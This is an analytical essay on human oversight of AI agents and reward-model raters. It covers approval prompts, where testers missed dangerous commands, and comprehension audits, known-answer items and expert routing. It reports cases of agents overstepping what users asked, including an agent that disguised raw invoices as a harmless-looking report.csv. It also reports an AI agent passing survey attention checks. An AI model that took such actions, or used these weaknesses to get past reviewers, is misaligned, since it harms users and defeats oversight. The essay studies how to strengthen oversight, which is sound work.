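Human review is most valuable where the automated check fails. If the testers and the check made errors independently, the testers would have caught 13.6% of the 116 commands the check missed, or about 16. They caught 6, or about 5%.

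To see what this means for a system that uses both, let c be the share of dangerous commands that the check catches and h the share of its misses that people catch. Then

total detection = c + (1 − c) × h

With c at 0.890 and h at 0.052, total detection is 89.6%, so having a person review every command added only 0.6 percentage points to what the check caught alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the total would have been about 90.5%, still a small gain because the testers caught so little overall. If people could catch half of what the check missed, the total would be about 94.5%.

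The shortfall from 16 to 6 probably means that commands that are hard for the check are also hard for people. Chance would rarely produce a shortfall this large if every tester had seen a different command. But Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands it used, and if a few difficult ones account for most of the 116 misses, the result depends heavily on them.

### How far to trust the comparison

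Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers also had little at stake, and people may approve a command in a test environment that they would refuse on their own computer.

Anthropic examined sessions from real projects that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is consistent with the earlier evidence, but users had chosen their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

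The August post gives no false-block rate, the share of safe actions that the check wrongly stops. This is a serious omission, because a check that blocked everything would also have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article from March 2026, reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' work. If such mistakes are independent, a session of 200 actions has about a 55% chance of at least one. The agent can usually find another way to proceed, so most wrong blocks should force a retry rather than end the task. The earlier version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted.

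The testers' score has a similar problem, because some testers may have rejected the prompt without recognising the danger. People reject 3% of prompts in ordinary use. If the testers would also have rejected 3% regardless of content, the correction for guessing used for quizzes puts the share who recognised the danger at (0.136 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03), or about 11%. After 50 prompts, it would be about 2%.

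### Inattention or missing information

A tester who approved the dangerous command may not have read it, or may have read it without understanding it. The experiment recorded only the decision, so we can't tell which happened. A fall from 17% to 5% looks more like inattention, because people don't forget what a command does during a session. Early failures could have either cause. The vendor could have shown testers the command again afterwards and asked what it would do. Testers who had approved it but then explained it correctly probably hadn't read it the first time.

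Sometimes even a careful reader can't tell from an approval prompt that an action is harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file called report.csv and then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The prompt shows the correct recipient and a harmless-looking file name, but it doesn't show that the file contains the raw invoices.

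Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per prompt. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
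| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Twelve requests are too few for repetition to explain a false approval rate of 55%. People approved fewer harmful requests as the prompts gave them more information and their comprehension improved. It is unclear whether the last prompt reduced false approvals compared with the log, because the data are compatible with anything from a 20-point decrease to a 4-point increase. The volunteers also saw harmful requests far more often than most overseers would, which may have made them unusually suspicious.

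Inattention and uninformative prompts both contribute to problems outside experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and traces 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for the user to judge the request. For instance, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do.

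### Fewer and larger decisions

More informative prompts take longer to review. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, a hundred short prompts would take about 27 minutes and a hundred of the most informative ones about 55. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even non-technical staff would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. An operator who wants overseers to read carefully therefore has to ask for their approval less often.

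One way to keep overseers attentive is to have them approve a plan and then let the agent carry it out. People rejected 39% of plans and 3% of prompts, which gives this idea some support, but Anthropic didn't randomly assign them to review one or the other. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of file changes are much more informative. Either the size of the decision or the amount of information could therefore explain the difference in rejection rates.

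An agent can also take a harmful action while carrying out a sound plan. An overseer might rightly approve a plan to delete old build files, but the agent's command might also delete customer records. Software should therefore compare each action with the approved plan and stop the agent when an action goes beyond it or can't be undone. The overseer would then see fewer requests, and a larger share of them would be worth reading. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Given the testers' poor results, that advice makes sense only if such reviews are rare enough for people to do them properly.

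Many experienced users no longer approve each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may be watching the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This can catch a mistake that develops slowly, but a command that deletes records may finish before anyone can react.

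Larger decisions don't guarantee independent judgement, because experts can spend time on a consequential decision and still largely adopt an AI agent's view. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), 50 experienced analysts assessed a policy with the help of an AI agent. For each of several important choices, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Following the agent wasn't a mistake, since both options were defensible, and the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a bad one.

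This evidence supports cutting the number of requests, since people can't read everything. The claim that they will catch more dangers in plans than in approval prompts is plausible but untested. An operator could test it by planting the same danger in a plan for half the overseers and in a command for the rest.

### Breaks and required reasons

The case for breaks is weaker. A break might restore attention if it wears out over 50 prompts, but Anthropic didn't test this. Even if a break restored testers to their early performance, they would still miss about 83% of dangerous commands. An operator could test whether breaks help by giving a random half of overseers a break before showing everyone one planted dangerous command. If breaks raised the detection rate from 5% to 17%, about 100 people in each group would usually be enough to reveal the difference.

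Fatigue may affect raters differently from people who approve requests. Raters who compare two answers have no approve button to click by default, so when tired they may just pick the longer or more confident answer. Including questions with known answers at random points in a shift would show whether accuracy falls and when raters need a break.

Many review systems ask people to explain a rejection but not an approval, which makes approval easier, especially for someone in a hurry. Requiring a reason for both would remove that advantage, but there is little evidence that it would improve decisions. In the experiment with swapped answers, people readily wrote reasons for choices they hadn't made. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Overseers who must explain every approval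 might paste in the agent's summary.

A narrower question would be harder to answer without looking. For example, an overseer approving a deletion might have to select which of the listed folders the command will remove. A rater judging the paracetamol answer might have to name every medicine the user would be taking. A wrong answer would show that someone hasn't read carefully enough to approve, though a correct one wouldn't prove that they understand the danger. The survey of developers offers a little indirect support. Those who inspected the exact changes to a file before accepting code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review, though they may simply have been more careful people. Even a short question becomes a nuisance if it appears a hundred times a day, so operators should reserve these questions for actions that can't be undone and answers that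 could cause serious harm.

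## Checking understanding across a large rating operation

A rating operation may employ thousands of people. Giving each of 5,000 raters a ten-minute teach-back session with a member of staff would take 833 hours, and the operator might have to repeat the sessions whenever the task changed. Medical researchers faced the same problem when they began to enrol people through websites and phone apps. Volunteers can join some of these studies without speaking to anyone, so the researchers check their understanding with a short quiz.

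### Quizzes in electronic consent

The mPower study used an iPhone app to track symptoms of Parkinson's disease, and accepted people without the disease for comparison. According to *Formative Evaluation of Participant Experience With Mobile eConsent* (Doerr, Truong and colleagues, 2017), volunteers read a series of consent screens by themselves, then answered five questions. Anyone who got a question wrong went back to the first screen and could try again as often as they liked. In six months, 9,846 people completed the process and enrolled.

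Doerr and colleagues don't report how many attempts people needed or how many gave up. A perfect score is weaker evidence of understanding when attempts are unlimited. Someone who knows three of the answers and has to guess the other two, each with two options, can pass by the fourth attempt by trying every combination, without learning anything.

Some people who passed the quiz still had misunderstandings. When the app asked participants how they would improve the study, one asked whether its exercises helped with Parkinson's disease, although the app only measured symptoms. Another planned a break of a couple of months and hoped to return "if that's permissible", even though two of the five quiz questions covered the right to skip activities or leave. Among the people without Parkinson's whose comments the researchers analysed, about half raised questions or concerns about their role in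 the study. The researchers had asked for suggestions and most participants sent none, so the comments can't show how common these misunderstandings were. Some people may also have forgotten things they knew when they passed.

Other studies handle wrong answers in various ways. *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program* describes an app that, like mPower, returns people to the beginning. In the rural cancer registry described in *Engaging rural communities in cancer prevention and control research*, people see the correct information after each wrong answer. This saves them from rereading what they already understood, but without a second question the researchers can't tell whether the correction worked.

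All of Us, a health research programme run by the US National Institutes of Health, aims to enrol at least a million people. In *Implementing a universal informed consent process* (Doerr, Grayson and colleagues, 2019), the people who designed the consent process call its quiz a "learning reinforcement tool" and mention no pass mark. Under the programme's protocol for enrolling children, *AoURP Peds Supplement V2.0*, parents also answer questions before signing, to reinforce important points and correct common misunderstandings.

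Doerr, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the All of Us research program's informed consent process*, analysed quiz answers from nearly 250,000 participants. More than 95% knew that the programme was different from medical care, that joining was voluntary and that they could withdraw. They were less sure about the risk to their privacy. In a group this large, even a 4% error rate would mean 10,000 people needed help. The researchers also interviewed a small number of people with very low health literacy, who did not know many common words in the consent materials or took them to mean something else. Someone who misunderstands a word may answer a quiz question correctly and still misunderstand the study.

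The Harvard Personal Genome Project gave volunteers a study guide and required them to pass an exam before they could enrol. *Participatory Disease Surveillance Systems* reports that the exam was the main barrier to joining and that almost 60% of users dropped out. Some of them probably decided that the exam was too much trouble, so the dropout rate doesn't show how many people were unable to understand the project.

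Allowing unlimited attempts at a comprehension test is a greater weakness in a rating operation than in a health study, because raters have a financial reason to keep trying. If everyone who starts work has a perfect final score, that score can't distinguish between them. The operator should keep each rater's first-attempt results, which show who struggled and which instructions need rewriting.

### Known-answer items and pass marks

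An operator can test raters during ordinary work by mixing in known-answer items, which experts have already judged, and setting a pass mark.

If raters must get at least 18 of 20 items right to pass, someone who judges 70% of such items correctly has about a 3.5% chance of passing, while someone who judges 90% correctly has about a 32% chance of failing. Lowering the pass mark to 17 would fail fewer of the better raters but admit more weak ones. A longer test would reduce both errors.

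| Pass mark | Chance that a rater with 70% accuracy passes | Chance that a rater with 90% accuracy fails |
|---|---|---|
| 17 out of 20 | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| 18 out of 20 | 3.5% | 32.3% |
| 41 out of 50 | 4.0% | 2.5% |

These percentages matter more in a large workforce. If 4,000 raters are 90% accurate and 1,000 are 70% accurate, a pass mark of 18 out of 20 excludes about 965 of the weaker raters and 1,290 of the better ones, so most of the people it excludes are good at the job. A 50-item test with a pass mark of 41 would exclude about 960 weaker raters and 100 better ones.

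If one task in 20 is a known-answer item, a rater will have done 1,000 tasks by the time the operator has a result from fifty such items. The other 950 tasks are real ratings, which the operator can hold back from the reward model until the rater passes.

Raters also become familiar with the items. If each of 5,000 raters sees 50 items from a stock of 200, each item appears 1,250 times on average. Raters who discuss the items online could soon learn to recognise many of them, so the operator needs a steady supply of new ones.

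The most serious limitation is that these are all tasks with answers somebody has been able to settle. Experts can quickly agree that an answer recommending paracetamol every hour is dangerous, so it makes a convenient test item. An answer about combining five prescription drugs might take a pharmacist an afternoon to check, and two pharmacists might disagree about it. An operator in a hurry will leave it out of the test, even though raters are most likely to go wrong on answers like this.

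Suppose 80% of real outputs resemble the known-answer items, and raters judge 90% of those correctly but only 50% of the rest. Their test score is 90%, but their overall accuracy is 82%. If further training makes the difficult outputs more misleading and raters' accuracy on them falls to 30%, their overall accuracy drops to 78%. Their test score stays at 90% because their accuracy on the known-answer items hasn't changed.

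To make the test more realistic, the operator can draw a random sample of real outputs and pay experts to spend as long on each as they need. The outputs the experts settle become known-answer items. The operator should also record how many they couldn't settle, because a good test score isn't evidence of raters' accuracy on those.

### How many raters to check

An operator who can't examine every rater thoroughly can examine a random sample. The right sample size depends on whether the operator only wants to detect a problem or needs to know how large it is.

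To notice a problem, the operator needs at least one failure in the sample. If a share f of all raters would fail the check, the chance that n randomly chosen raters all pass is (1 − f)ⁿ. The probability D of finding at least one failure is therefore

D = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

and solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − f)

If 5% of raters would fail a check of their understanding, the operator needs to check 45 raters for a 90% chance of finding at least one who fails. It needs to check nine if 25% would fail and 230 if 1% would.

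A sample with no failures can come from a workforce where many raters don't understand the task. If 5% of raters would fail the check, or 250 people in a workforce of 5,000, a sample of 45 will contain no failures about 10% of the time. The formula also doesn't count people who don't understand the task but would pass by luck. If 5% of raters don't understand and half of them would pass, the failure rate is only 2.5%, and the operator needs 91 checks instead of 45.

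Estimating the failure rate takes a larger sample. For a margin of error E with 95% confidence, the usual formula is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

where p is the true failure rate. The operator doesn't know p in advance, so the safe choice is 50%, which gives the largest sample. An estimate within five percentage points then takes 385 checks. If the operator has good reason to expect a rate near 10%, about 139 will do. The size of the workforce makes little difference. A sample of 385 is enough for 50,000 raters, and with 5,000 the number only falls to 357.

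These formulas assume independent checks, but several ratings by the same person aren't independent. Suppose 77 raters give five ratings each. If each person's ratings tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of 0.2, the 385 ratings provide about as much information as 214 ratings from different people.

A sample may also fail to reveal where the problem is. Suppose the instructions are badly translated into one language, and the 5% of raters who work in that language all fail the check. A sample of 45 would include about two of them, and their failures might look unrelated. The operator would find the cause almost at once if it sampled a few raters from each language.

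### Comprehension audits

An operator with only a few dozen people to check can question them in depth. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes oral examinations for staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues fear that people are approving work they no longer understand.

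In public AI projects, between early 2024 and June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their original rate where there was evidence that AI had helped write the code, and to 46% elsewhere. Meanwhile, the typical regular contributor began submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would have fallen to about 35%. Reviewers may therefore be working as hard as ever, but they are giving each line less attention.

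In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose and study a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to the way a model is trained. They then call the people responsible, at short notice, to a meeting that might last up to 90 minutes. Staff have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI tools to find and display material, but not to analyse it or compose answers.

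Bodkin and colleagues expect people to understand some aspects of the work more deeply than others. The last column of the table shows how an operator might adapt these expectations to a rater who has judged the paracetamol answer.

| Depth | What AI company staff must explain | What a rater might have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | The design, how the software behaves and the process they followed | What the answer tells the user to do, and how the rater checked that it was safe |
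| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results | How reliable the drug reference is |
| Limited understanding | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour, only as far as the field understands them | Why the model wrote the answer that way |

A team passes if at least one member can answer adequately on each important aspect. That is reasonable when a group shares responsibility for one piece of work, but it doesn't suit raters who judge alone, because a colleague's knowledge of what cold-and-flu drinks contain doesn't help a rater who never asks.

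The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the auditors confirm that the gap is closed. A team that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything. A team may appeal, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. A team that doesn't attend in time faces the same restrictions as one that failed.

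For a rater, the equivalent would be to set aside the ratings that the failure calls into question. If the operator has already trained a reward model on those ratings, it also needs to train a replacement without them, which requires a record of which ratings went into which reward model.

Lin and colleagues (2026) had already proposed a minimum level of understanding, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold". Bodkin and colleagues explain it as the point below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. Lin and colleagues would regularly test whether people meet it without AI help, and would have institutions act on poor results. Bodkin and colleagues add an independent examiner, a set of grades and a penalty decided in advance.

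Nobody has yet shown that either proposal works. Bodkin and colleagues haven't piloted their audits, and they describe their grading criteria as immature.

The time required looks manageable. If two auditors meet three members of staff for 90 minutes, 45 audits take about 340 person-hours. Preparation would add much more, because auditors need to learn a company's systems much as a new engineer would. An operator could examine raters in less time, since the task is narrower. At 15 minutes each, 45 raters would take an examiner about 11 hours.

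Rehearsed answers are harder to deal with. Short notice leaves little time to study, and auditors can depart from their planned questions when an answer sounds memorised. Auditors also ask what people understood when they approved the work, and staff must disclose anything they have learned since. The disclosure rule depends on honesty, which the penalty discourages. Bodkin and colleagues want failure to carry no blame for individuals, but an engineer who admits to working something out the night before could delay a colleague's product launch, and a rater on a short contract may fear not getting another.

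The result also depends on the auditor's skill. A weak auditor may accept a confident explanation that is wrong, or fail someone who knows the work but is nervous or speaking a second language. Bodkin and colleagues recommend giving people time and repeating their answers back to them to confirm the meaning. They acknowledge that few organisations have the necessary expertise, and that many of these depend on AI companies for access or income. As a simple safeguard, a second auditor could grade recordings without knowing the first grade. If the two often disagree, the grades depend too much on the individual auditor.

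Audits may be most useful for their effect on raters who aren't audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to trust automated advice. An operator could test whether this holds for raters by telling a random half of them that they may have to explain any of today's ratings tomorrow, then comparing how many planted errors each half catches.

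### Raters who use chatbots

Online quizzes, known-answer items and written explanations work only if the answers are the rater's own. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace to summarise medical abstracts. The researchers estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may have less reason to ask a chatbot. But chatbots have become much better since then, and raters who have to explain every choice in writing are as tempted to use one as those workers were.

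Attention checks are unlikely to catch this. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood described an AI agent that filled in online surveys as if it were a person and passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

A rater who copies from a good chatbot will also do well on known-answer items, since those tend to be the tasks with clear answers. The operator will then mistake the chatbot's accuracy for the rater's care. If the chatbot makes the same mistakes as the model under review, the copied ratings won't catch them. Pooling ratings may not solve this. If 40% of raters copy the same chatbot, about 35% of three-person panels will include at least two copiers, and the chatbot's answer will have the majority on those panels.

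Known-answer items could help detect raters who copy from chatbots if the operator included some that popular chatbots get wrong. Suppose there are ten such items with two options each, and people working under supervision choose the chatbot's wrong answer 40% of the time. If their errors are independent, each person has about a 0.2% chance of matching the chatbot on nine or more items. A rater who does so has probably copied, but people can share a chatbot's misconceptions, so the operator should talk to the rater before taking action. The operator would need to replace the items whenever the chatbots improve.

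Live questioning is harder to evade, especially if the examiner asks the rater to share their screen. Some operators may prefer to allow chatbots, ask raters to record when they use them, and test the effect as they would with any other AI assistant.

### Could an AI examiner do the questioning?

An AI examiner could make teach-back affordable for thousands of raters by holding a short conversation with each one, asking follow-up questions and explaining what they had missed. This would work only if the examiner could tell a good answer from a bad one.

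The teach-back form used by the Utah Genome Project (2025) shows the kind of judgement staff have to make. For one question, participants say what information they expect to receive from the research. Acceptable replies are that they expect nothing, or only general news in a newsletter, and not personal results. Staff record whether the participant understood the first time, whether they reviewed the material again, and whether understanding afterwards was good, satisfactory or poor. Someone who replies "I'll hear what you find" might mean either the newsletter or their own results, so staff have to notice the ambiguity and ask.

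An AI examiner, like an AI assistant, may share a rater's mistake about the cold-and-flu drink and so pass the rater. A pharmacist should therefore write the marking guide and include the wrong answers that the examiner must not accept. If a rater uses a chatbot to answer an AI examiner's typed questions, the operator will learn nothing about the rater.

Bodkin and colleagues would let auditors use AI to prepare, but require them to grade from their own understanding. That is sensible for 17 audits a quarter, but having people grade 5,000 raters would take about 833 hours at ten minutes each. An operator could instead let the AI examine everyone. To check the AI, human examiners would grade a random sample of recorded sessions without seeing its grades. A sample of 385 sessions would take about 64 hours.

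The operator should look separately at the raters the AI examiner wrongly passed and those it wrongly failed, because its overall agreement with human examiners can be misleading. If 90% of raters understand the task, an AI examiner that passed everyone would agree with perfect human examiners 90% of the time.

Even 385 sessions would include only about 38 raters who didn't understand, too few for a precise estimate of how often the AI passes such people. If it wrongly passed 20% of them, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. Staff could add cases by posing as raters with particular misunderstandings, such as believing that an expert corrects every answer before users see it. The AI should fail all of these simulated raters. The human examiners need the pharmacist's guide too, since they could otherwise approve the same mistakes as the AI.

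### Whose preferences remain after screening

Any test that removes raters can also change which answers most of the remaining raters prefer. In earlier work on harmful prompts, keeping only the more consistent raters reversed some majority verdicts. A comprehension test could unintentionally do the same.

Suppose 70% of raters are graduates, and 90% of graduates pass a test but only 60% of non-graduates do. Keeping only the raters who pass reduces the share of non-graduates from 30% to 22%. If 45% of graduates and 65% of non-graduates prefer the shorter of two answers, its share of the vote falls from 51% to 49.4%, so it loses even though no rater's preference has changed.

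For a factual question, this may be acceptable in exchange for more accurate ratings. For a question of taste, it isn't, which is another reason to keep the tone scores of raters who fail only the truth test. If some people can't do the task, the operator can give more weight to those who remain from their group. In this example, counting each remaining non-graduate 1.5 times as much as a graduate restores the original balance. But the weighted ratings represent non-graduates' views only if those who passed have the same preferences as those who failed. That may not hold, because people who find long answers hard to read may be more likely both to fail the test and to prefer short answers.

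The operator can check for this by asking everyone for a few preferences before the test and comparing the preferences of those who later pass, fail or give up. It should also check whether any group fails the test far more often than others. If one does, the questions may contain words that its members understand differently, as happened with the consent materials for All of Us. Cognitive interviews with a few people who failed could identify those words.

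## Handling outputs that no available rater understands

Even with good training and assistance, raters will see some outputs that none of them can judge. Suppose a user asks how to take five prescription drugs together, and the model replies with a schedule of doses and times. The raters can tell whether the reply is polite and well organised, but not whether the schedule is safe. The operator has several options for handling such a reply, most of them better than recording a guess.

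### Letting raters abstain

The simplest option is to let raters skip the task, which works well if someone better qualified can take it or the operator can do without the rating. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* describes how this option was restricted in December 2024, based on internal guidelines that TechCrunch had seen. Until then, raters at GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm that evaluates answers from Google's Gemini models, could skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Under the new rule, they were not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge. They had to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor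 objected that the point of skipping was to give the task to someone better.

Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the change shouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since raters would judge only the parts they understood. This defence is reasonable if raters score accuracy and style separately and Google disregards accuracy scores from people who don't know the field. But Google's statement doesn't rule out indirect effects. For example, if a developer uses aggregate ratings to choose between two versions of a model, unreliable ratings can lead it to release the worse one.

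Nine months later, some raters were still judging accuracy in fields they didn't know. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reproduces a Guardian article for which Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. One had recently been required to check the accuracy of answers on astrophysics and mathematics despite having "no knowledge" of either. Another, a writer, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Google again replied that the ratings did not directly affect its models. These ten workers may not be typical, and the practice may have changed since.

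If ratings do train a reward model, a forced rating can do more damage than a missing one. Suppose 100 raters compare a safe drug schedule with a dangerous one. Sixty of them understand the schedules, and 57 of those choose the safe one. The effect on the reward model depends on what the other 40 do. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of ratings that favour the safe answer.

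| What the other 40 raters do | Share of ratings for the safe answer | Gap between the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the task | 95% | 2.9 |
| Guess at random | 77% | 1.2 |
| Choose the more confident answer, which is the dangerous one | 57% | 0.3 |

If raters who don't understand the answers skip the comparison, the gap between the safe and dangerous answers' scores depends only on the informed raters, though having fewer ratings makes the estimate less precise. If they guess at random, the gap shrinks, and training does less to steer the language model away from dangerous answers. If only half the raters understood and the rest followed the confident tone, the dangerous answer would win a narrow majority, as in the earlier panel example, and the reward model would score it higher. Recording "I can't tell" as a tie usually has the same effect, on average, as a random guess, because the tie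 counts as half a vote for each answer.

As with InstructGPT's contractors, abstention works only when raters realise that they don't understand. Raters who are paid per completed task also lose income by skipping, so the operator should pay them for the time they spent. Some raters may skip tasks just because they are long or tedious, which known-answer items on topics they have already handled well can reveal. Skips will cluster on the hardest topics, leaving the reward model to score answers on those topics with little or no training data about them. The operator should therefore count skips by topic and find another source of judgements for topics with many skips.

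### Sending the output to an expert

If an expert can settle the question and a mistake would cause serious harm, the operator should send the output to that expert. Large rating operations may already employ such experts. Bansal reports that GlobalLogic's "super raters" included small groups with highly specialised knowledge, and that their pay started at $21 an hour, compared with $16 for generalists. A practising pharmacist would cost more, so the operator should send the outputs that could do the most harm first.

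Experts can't correct mistakes in outputs they never see. Suppose 10,000 medical answers include 500 with an error that only a pharmacist would catch. Raters flag 1,000 answers as too hard, including 300 of those 500. Even if pharmacists catch all 300, 200 errors remain among the 9,000 answers that raters thought they could handle. If pharmacists also checked a random sample of 300 unflagged answers, they would find about six or seven of these errors, enough to show the operator that raters are overconfident.

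Experts may also disagree. When ratings at GlobalLogic didn't match, the raters met to reach a consensus, and one worker told Bansal that in practice the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers. The operator should record each expert's judgement before any discussion. If two pharmacists still disagree about the drug schedule after comparing their reasons, the operator should treat the answer as unsettled, because an agreed rating would train the reward model as if the experts were certain.

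### Asking specialists what they can rule out

Some questions cross so many fields that no single expert can answer them. A heart specialist may not know what is causing a patient's chest pain but may be able to rule out the heart. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such partial judgements to estimate how often an AI system is right.

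Their method is for multiple-choice questions, with a different specialist responsible for each option. For each question, the researchers pick one specialist at random and ask only whether that specialist's option is correct. A "yes" gives the full answer, while a "no" rules out one option. Let K be the number of options and q the share of "no" cases in which the AI avoided the option that the specialist ruled out. The AI's accuracy is then estimated as

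A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose an AI system diagnoses 400 patients with chest pain, choosing between a heart, lung, digestive or muscular cause. For each patient, one of four specialists judges only whether the cause lies in their own field. On average, the specialists confirm their own option for 100 patients and rule it out for 300. The AI had chosen the ruled-out option in 30 of those 300 cases, so q, the share in which it avoided that option, is 0.9. Its estimated accuracy is therefore 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

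The formula works because the specialist was chosen at random. When the AI is wrong, the specialist who says "no" is equally likely to be responsible for any of the three wrong options, so the AI's choice should match the excluded option a third of the time. With 30 matches, probably about 90 of the 300 diagnoses were wrong.

The 70% estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Suppose the AI was also right for 72 of the 100 patients with a confirmed cause. Averaging the two estimates, with more weight on the more precise one, would give about 71%, with a margin of seven points. Knowing the correct diagnosis for all 400 patients would reduce the margin to 4.5 points.

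Ruling out one option provides less information than giving the answer. To match the precision of one full answer, the operator needs 1 + (K − 2) / A exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is about four in this example, but 71 with 16 options and an AI that is right only 20% of the time.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard exams for AI models. They combined 300 full answers (120 for GPQA) with a larger number of exclusions, and compared the estimate with the model's accuracy on the whole exam.

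| Exam | Accuracy on the whole exam | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.5% | 65.1% |
| MATH, answering directly | 44.2% | 44.9% |
| MATH, reasoning step by step | 83.9% | 83.9% |

The combined estimates were off by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.9 for the full answers alone, so adding the exclusions helped only a little. Exclusions alone worked poorly on a set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries. They gave an accuracy estimate of 10.8%, with a standard deviation of 16 points, while a set of full answers gave 19.4%.

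No specialists took part in these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the exclusions from the known correct answers, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't show how reliably people can rule out options. If the specialists in the chest pain example wrongly ruled out their own field in 10% of the cases where it was the cause, whether or not the AI was right, the estimate from exclusions would fall from 70% to about 64%.

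Yin and colleagues also used the scores to guide software that automatically designs AI workflows, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests. The team tried two versions of the score and reported the better one, which somewhat inflates the results.

The method estimates how often a system is right, but it usually can't establish that a particular answer is correct. For example, ruling out the heart still leaves three possible causes. A specialist can show that an answer is wrong if the AI chose the option the specialist ruled out. The method also requires a list of options that includes the right one, and the five-drug schedule has no such list. A heart specialist and a kidney specialist could each find nothing wrong with the schedule in their own field and miss an interaction that neither field covers.

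### Replacing understanding with an external check

Sometimes software can check an output that people can't follow. The simplest checks are tests, such as running a program on inputs with known results. Tests work well when they cover most of what could go wrong, but a program can pass every test and fail on other inputs, as some did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Similarly, a drug database could check each of the ten pairs in a five-drug schedule for interactions, but it may have no entry for most of the 16 combinations of three or more drugs.

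Formal proof is much stronger because it can cover every case. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof about how quickly computers can multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains the result. The usual method for multiplying two n-by-n grids takes about n³ operations. Researchers had reduced the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, and many expected the lowest possible value to be 2. According to the proof, it is exactly 9/4. For very large grids, doubling n would therefore multiply the work by about 4.8 with the best possible method, compared with 8 for the usual one.

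Few people could check the argument by reading it, but OpenAI formalised the proof of the matrix multiplication exponent in Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports rebuilding the formal proof from its source files and running two separate checkers, both of which accepted it. Someone who trusts the checkers can skip the 111-page argument but still has to understand the formal statement, which OpenAI put in a short, readable file. The file defines which operations a program may use, counts each as one unit, requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly, and defines the exponent.

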